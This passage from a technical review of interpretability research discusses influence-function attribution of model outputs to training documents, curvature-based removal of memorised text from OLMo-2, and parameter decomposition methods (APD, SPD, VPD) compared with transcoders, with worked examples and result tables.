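∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))
```

A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes a hundredth of what it would with the log-odds loss on the right. Tokens that state a fact are often the ones the model has learned best, so they contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient. In one dataset with misleading documents, a plain inner product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Switching to the log-odds loss raised recall to 0.35, and then counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 1.00.

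Yu and colleagues then tested the change on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest number of removed documents, factual accuracy fell by:

| Method | Cross-entropy | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of gradients | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

TRAK was modified only to use log-odds, while the other two methods used both log-odds and the ten-token rule. The results are strong evidence that the modified scores find documents the model relied on. But the model was trained on cross-entropy, so the derivation above no longer applies to the modified scores. They probably work because a document's gradient shrinks as the model learns from it, which makes the gradient at the end of training a poor record of what the model learned from that document.

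Pretraining is a harder case. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern. One pattern was the use of words like "anymore", which need a negation. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern from 86% to 54%, close to chance, so the model trained on the full data had evidently learned the pattern from them. The team then checked whether influence functions ranked such sentences highly. To isolate the pattern, they took each training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence and subtracted its influence on an ungrammatical version.

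Up to 86% of the top-ten sentences contained the pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", and up to 51% did for the "anymore" type. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search found them every time. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". K-FAC did best on all four patterns tested, and plain gradient similarity did worst.

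Results for facts were weaker. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named just one. Training used a single random seed per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) supports the idea that the seemingly unrelated sentences matter. Removing influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical pattern in question lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. Such checks take a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours in this case.

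*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Influence functions are still useful for finding candidate documents, but showing that a particular document caused an output requires retraining.

### Memorised text and flat directions

Curvature can also help locate memorised text in the weights. Earlier work found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, since a small change to the weights can disrupt exact recall. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that when curvature is averaged over many examples, the directions for memorised text should instead be among the flatter ones. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised texts has a curvature of 100 along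 a direction of its own, and all the texts have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. The average curvature is then 0.1 along each text's own direction and 1 along the shared one.

Their method needs no examples of memorised text to compute the directions. They ran OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, on about 20 million tokens and computed the two K-FAC factors for its feed-forward matrices. They then rewrote each matrix W as a sum of outer products of the factors' eigenvectors:

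```
W = Σ_ij c_ij v_i u_jᵀ        curvature of term ij:  μ_i λ_j
```

Here v_i and μ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the activation factor, and u_j and λ_j are those of the backward-signal factor. In the gate and up matrices of three late layers, they kept the highest-curvature terms that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

They tested the edited model on passages it had memorised from its training data, giving it 64 tokens and checking whether it continued with the exact next 48. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of historical quotations. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to remove, and a version of their own approach that deletes the smallest singular values of a matrix and ignores curvature:

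| Model | Passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet had been trained on similar passages but not on quotations, to which it generalised poorly. The K-FAC edit worked on both, but it also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text by 20%. Deleting small singular values worked about as well, so these results alone don't show that curvature is needed. The evidence for curvature is better in a smaller model with 1 billion weights, where 28% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 40% survived the deletion of small singular values.

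The K-FAC edit also works better than the singular-value edit in an image model that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of the images. The model reproduced 82% of the wrong labels before editing and 3.5% after either edit. It gave the true label for 66.5% of these images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit. The K-FAC edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

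The language model's other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit two explanations, since the model may have memorised such sums or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

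The ranking by curvature ignores each term's size, c_ij. To second order, and if the terms don't interact, deleting a term raises the loss by ½ c_ij² μ_i λ_j, so a large term in a flat direction can matter more than a small term in a sharp one. Deleting thousands of terms at once is also a much larger change than the quadratic approximation assumes. The experiments show that the edit works in these models, but the curvature alone doesn't predict how much damage it will do. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorised text, which may return with further training.

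Curvature with respect to the input is a different measure. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that this curvature could signal when an image generator had begun to memorise its training data, but did not reflect how many copies of an image the data contained.

Damping in influence functions reduces estimated influence most along flat directions in weight space. If memorised text depends mainly on those directions, a large damping term could hide the influence of the documents that a model has memorised.

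## Assigning a model's behaviour to parts of its weights

Merullo and colleagues deleted thousands of terms from a model's weights at once and measured which abilities suffered. Finding the part of the weights behind one behaviour would require removing each candidate separately and rerunning the model, and a large model has far too many candidates for that. Gradient attribution instead uses a derivative to estimate the effect of each removal.

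### Estimating the effect of a removal

Researchers call the removal of part of a network an ablation. Let P be a vector in weight space that contains the weights to be removed and zeros everywhere else. Removing them changes the weights by −P, so to first order

```
change in output when P is removed  ≈  −J P
```

where J is the parameter Jacobian at the given input. For a single weight, the estimate is minus the derivative times the weight. One backward pass per output gives J, which then provides an estimate for every candidate part.

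For the one-number head at the second token of 1, 3, the estimates are right for some weights and wrong for others:

| Weight set to zero | Derivative × weight | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_v | 2.905 × 1 | −2.905 | −2.905 |
| w_q | 0.542 × 0.5 | −0.271 | −0.905 |
| w_k | 0.271 × 1 | −0.271 | −0.905 |

The estimate for w_v is exact because the output is linear in w_v. The other two estimates are too small because the softmax is close to saturation, where a small change in the scores barely changes the attention weights. The gap between the estimated and actual changes widens as saturation increases. At w_q = 2, the estimate for the query weight is −0.00015, while the actual change is −1.

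The estimate can even be exactly zero for a part whose removal changes the output. For example, a part with 0.5 in the place of w_q and −1 in the place of w_k is one of the head's null directions, so its estimated effect is zero. Removing it leaves w_q = 0 and w_k = 2, and the output falls by 0.905.

### What integrated gradients repair

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs, and the same calculation works for weights. It replaces the derivative at the current weights with the average derivative along a path from a baseline, usually zero, to the current weights. For the query weight, the derivatives along the path are:

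| w_q | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 3 | 2.615 | 1.790 | 1.035 | 0.542 |

The average over the whole path is 1.81, and 1.81 × 0.5 = 0.905, the true effect. The match is exact because the integral of a derivative equals the difference between the function's values at the endpoints. The five values in the table, with half weight on the two endpoints, give an estimate of 0.901.

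For one weight, however, this method takes more computation than an ablation, since setting w_q to zero and rerunning the head gives the same number in one forward pass. The method saves computation only if all the weights share a path. If w_q, w_k and w_v grow together from zero to their current values, with w_o fixed at 1, the attributions are 2.395 for w_v and 0.255 each for w_q and w_k. These add up to the output of 2.905, but the attribution for w_q is even further from its ablation effect than the plain estimate was.

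The separate ablation effects are 2.905, 0.905 and 0.905. They add up to 4.715, so no set of scores that adds up to the output could match all three. Removing w_q and w_k together lowers the output by no more than removing either one alone. Integrated gradients correct for saturation along the chosen path, but they can't make interacting weights independent.

### Learning the parts: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

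Single weights are poor candidates for mechanisms because the symmetries of attention allow an individual query weight to take almost any value. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, published in January 2025, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which learns the parts from the network. Each part, called a parameter component, is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. Training has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should occupy few layers and have low rank within them (simplicity).

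For every input x, APD first scores each component P_c by gradient attribution:

```
A_c(x) = √( (1/d_out) · Σ_o ( Σ_w ∂f_o/∂w · P_c,w )² )
```

The inner sum, over all the weights w, gives one entry of J P_c, and the outer sum runs over the d_out outputs. The score is therefore the root mean square of the first-order changes that removing the component would cause. APD then keeps only the highest-scoring components, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output.

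The definition also requires that removing the unused components in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise, a decomposition could consist of a large set of unrelated networks, each expert at one of the original network's tasks, plus a last component equal to the original weights minus all the others. These components would sum to the original weights, and one of them would be enough to reproduce the output on any input, but they would contain no information about how the original network works. Nobody can test every combination, so APD uses the attributions as an approximate test.

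The experiments used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers believed they knew. One network compresses five input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The expected mechanisms are the five columns of the network's weight matrix. A singular value decomposition could find at most two components, but APD found all five. The components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the columns, but were about 11% too short. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 6.5% too short.

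In a second network, 50 neurons compute the function x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs. APD found a component for each input. When the researchers removed a random half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output changed little. Removing the active inputs' components as well raised the error sharply. Some components also computed part of the function for a second input, which was more common in a version of the network with its neurons spread over two layers.

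APD needed extensive tuning to get these results, and each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Gradient attributions are also likely to fail when a softmax saturates, according to the paper, which suggests using integrated gradients or learned masks instead. None of the three toy networks contains attention, so the experiments could not show how much this failure would matter in a transformer.

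### Replacing attributions with learned masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) dropped the attributions. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each the outer product of a vector that reads from the incoming activation and a vector that writes to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. Subcomponents that are always used together can later be grouped into a larger component.

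For every subcomponent and input, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

```
mask = g + (1 − g) · r        r random between 0 and 1
```

If a subcomponent's importance g is 1, it stays as it is, and if g is 0, the mask can shrink it by any amount. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high values of g, so g can stay high only on inputs where shrinking the subcomponent would change the output.

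In the one-number head, the query weight should get an importance of 0 on the sequence 3, 3, because its size doesn't affect the output there, and a high importance on 1, 3. At w_q = 2, gradient attribution gives an effect of 0.00015, but a random mask lowers the output by 0.12 on average, which is large enough to affect training.

On the toy networks with superposition, SPD recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the correct values. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of the five-feature network, SPD again succeeded, finding five subcomponents for the columns and two for the identity matrix, while APD failed. With neurons spread over three layers, SPD still found the expected components, although the results varied with the random seed.

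The two methods gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts. For the matrix leading out of them, APD again found about 100 components, one per function, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all used together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD was wrong because it had kept a badly chosen number of components per input. SPD's components do match the network's computation more closely, but this was supposed to be a test with a known answer, and they had not known the answer in advance for half of the weight matrices.

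### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Its method, VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), adds adversarial masks to SPD's random ones. During training, it uses gradient ascent to search the permitted masks for those that damage the model's output most. In the head with w_q = 2, a random mask on the query weight lowers the output by 0.12 on average, but the worst mask lowers it by 1. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are used too often, because a single rank-one matrix can otherwise combine two unrelated functions.

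A transformer predicts the causal importances from activations in all four layers. Based on its published dimensions, it has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices and ended up using about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 were in use at each token. The table gives the model's loss on new text when different parts of the decomposition stay in place. The last column is the share of the original model's training compute that it had used when it reached the same loss:

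| What remains | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All subcomponents, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 subcomponents per token thus perform about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. They capture a substantial part of the trained model's ability but miss much of what it learned later.

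The adversarial test, which searches for damaging masks, is harder. The KL divergence between the original and masked predictions, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore ruin the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness necessary, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from many unused parts into a large error. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they believe a better decomposition could be much more robust.

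Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one key subcomponent is active on the word "it", and one value subcomponent is active on words such as "and" and "but". Most query and key subcomponents in this layer span several heads. One query subcomponent works with one key subcomponent to produce attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing that query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent changed it very little. Analysing one head at a time would have split this behaviour into separate pieces.

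### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to decomposing weights is to decompose activations, for example with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using only a few active units per token. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers with either transcoders or the subcomponents from their own method, VPD, and measured how much the loss rose. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them.

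Part of this advantage came from the training objective. VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to match the activations in each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did as well as VPD or better, but only under the conditions they had trained in. The table shows the rise in loss depending on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations already altered by earlier replacements:

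| Method | Original activations | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A faithful copy of each layer should work in both settings. The transcoders in the second row had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors. Transcoders that were each trained with the other layers intact were less fragile, but all four together still raised the loss by 0.56–0.99.

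Transcoders also show feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder replaces one general unit with several narrower ones. The number of units in use grew almost in proportion to a transcoder's size, whereas the number of VPD subcomponents in use stayed nearly constant when the researchers increased the number available eightfold. They also report that 57% of the units in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This second comparison is weaker evidence because VPD subcomponents from different runs resemble one another much less than transcoder units do, which leaves fewer matches of any kind.

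### An edit by hand

If a subcomponent implements one step of a computation, changing it should change that step and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its write vector with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o". The edited model predicted the surprised face ":o" instead of other emoticons.

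The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA updates of the same weight matrix, trained to do the same thing with as few side effects as possible. An update trained on 10 examples changed predictions on nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions on the rest of the dataset more. An update trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit in both places. The edit confirms that the subcomponent has the role its activity suggests, but it doesn't yet offer a better way to edit models. The researchers picked this task because the model seemed to have several subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and most behaviours may not be so neatly separated.

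### Where gradients still serve

VPD uses ablations to determine which subcomponents matter, but it returns to gradients to trace how they influence one another. The result is an attribution graph for a prompt, in which each connection from a source to a target subcomponent has the strength

```
(derivative of target's activation by source's) × (source's activation) × (source's importance)
```

A subcomponent's activation is the inner product of its read vector with the incoming activation. The calculation blocks gradients through all other subcomponents, so it measures only direct influence. Apart from the last factor, the calculation is the gradient attribution from the start of the section, applied to a single token position. Multiplying a derivative by the source subcomponent's activation gives the first-order effect of scaling that subcomponent.

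In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once by simply switching off everything outside the graph:

| Search method | Subcomponents | Probability with the rest off | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
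| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two routes. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer, and the other detects the verb and favours a pronoun. The strongest connections in the larger graph follow the same routes, and removing the attention subcomponent at the end of the gender route changes the model's top prediction to "his". The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they don't include the parts of the model that suppress competing predictions. Many methods for finding circuits test a circuit only with the rest of the model switched off, so their explanations may well leave out such parts too.

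Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these graphs, like other gradient attributions, underestimate the effect of an ablation when a softmax is saturated, as with the query weight in the one-number head. Each connection also gives only the strength of one subcomponent's influence on another at one input, not the function that relates them.

They propose another use for gradients that they have not yet tried. Since subcomponents are directions in weight space, one could write the gradient of a training step as a combination of them and see which existing mechanisms the step strengthens or weakens.

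### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decompose gradients in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the method measures a loss between the network's output and a baseline output, takes the loss's gradient with respect to the weights, and looks for low-rank components, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct each gradient. Matena and Raffel similarly factorise Fisher matrices computed for individual examples.

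The one-number head shows how decomposing gradients differs from decomposing weights. With w_o fixed, its gradient with respect to (w_q, w_k, w_v) is proportional to (0.542, 0.271, 2.905) on the sequence 1, 3 and to (0, 0, 3) on 3, 3. Two components reconstruct both gradients, a query-key direction (2, 1, 0) and a value direction (0, 0, 1), and the second sequence needs only the value direction. These components correctly separate the head's two functions. But the query-key direction gives the larger entry to the smaller weight, since the head's query weight is 0.5 and its key weight is 1. It is the direction in which a small step changes the attention fastest, whereas APD and SPD are meant to find the weights that produce the attention.

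Like the eigenvectors in Lin's work, these components come from local derivatives, so they can miss a saturated mechanism. At w_q = 2, the query and key entries of the first gradient are nearly zero, so representing the attention pattern does little to help a method reconstruct the gradient, even though the output depends on that pattern. SPD avoids this problem by testing large changes directly, but it requires many more runs of the network.

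### Are mechanisms vectors in weight space?

All the decomposition methods above assume that a mechanism is a vector in weight space. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that weight space is the natural place to look for mechanisms, because gradient descent builds them by adding changes to the weights. A mechanism should lie somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and the full weight vector, which does everything the network does. Such a vector can also span several neurons, heads or layers, which a list of neurons or heads can't capture.

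The argument depends on what the paper calls parameter linearity. The mechanisms have to add up to the weights, and it must be possible to remove the unused ones in any combination. Attention makes this a strong requirement. Suppose a head contains two mechanisms, with query weights Q_1 and Q_2 and key weights K_1 and K_2. The scores depend on the product

```
(Q_1 + Q_2)(K_1 + K_2)ᵀ = Q_1 K_1ᵀ + Q_2 K_2ᵀ + Q_1 K_2ᵀ + Q_2 K_1ᵀ
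```

The last two terms belong to neither mechanism alone, so the two mechanisms are separate only if these terms have little effect when the model runs on real inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues explain attention scores using pairs of subcomponents. The second layer of their model has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, or 720 possible pairs. For the feed-forward layers, a rough measure suggests that most subcomponents interact weakly at the neurons, while a few interact with almost all the others. They call this analysis preliminary, and it doesn't measure how much the interactions affect the model's output.

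Another difficulty is that different runs find different vectors. Each decomposition was repeated with different random seeds, and every vector was compared with its closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for VPD's write vectors and 0.52 for its read vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, and a type that writes to several layers scored 0.61. Transcoders trained on the model's final output scored only 0.44 and 0.35, so the training objective probably accounts for much of the gap between VPD and the usual transcoders.

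This reproducibility is one of the better arguments for activation-based methods, which have also been easier to scale. Researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder, a related method that reconstructs activations, with 16 million units on a layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD has so far decomposed a model with 67 million weights. Activations are also more direct evidence of what a model represents at some point, such as whether it represents a text as being about a princess. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* itself describes parameter components as steps in an algorithm rather than representations of the input.

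Parameter decomposition also needs activations, because the weight vectors alone don't show when the model uses each one. The network that predicts VPD's causal importances takes activations as its input, and a language model labelled the subcomponents largely by reading excerpts on which they were important.

Supporters of weight decomposition reply that a transcoder is a different network with its own wider layers, so it can match a layer's output through a computation that the original model doesn't perform. The large errors under changed conditions support this objection, at least for transcoders trained on the final output. VPD's subcomponents always run inside the original architecture, so they can't fail in quite this way. That makes weight vectors a useful unit for describing a small model, but it doesn't establish that a network has one correct set of them. Bushnaq and colleagues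 are themselves unsure that one exists, because networks have so many equivalent solutions that many decompositions might be equally faithful.
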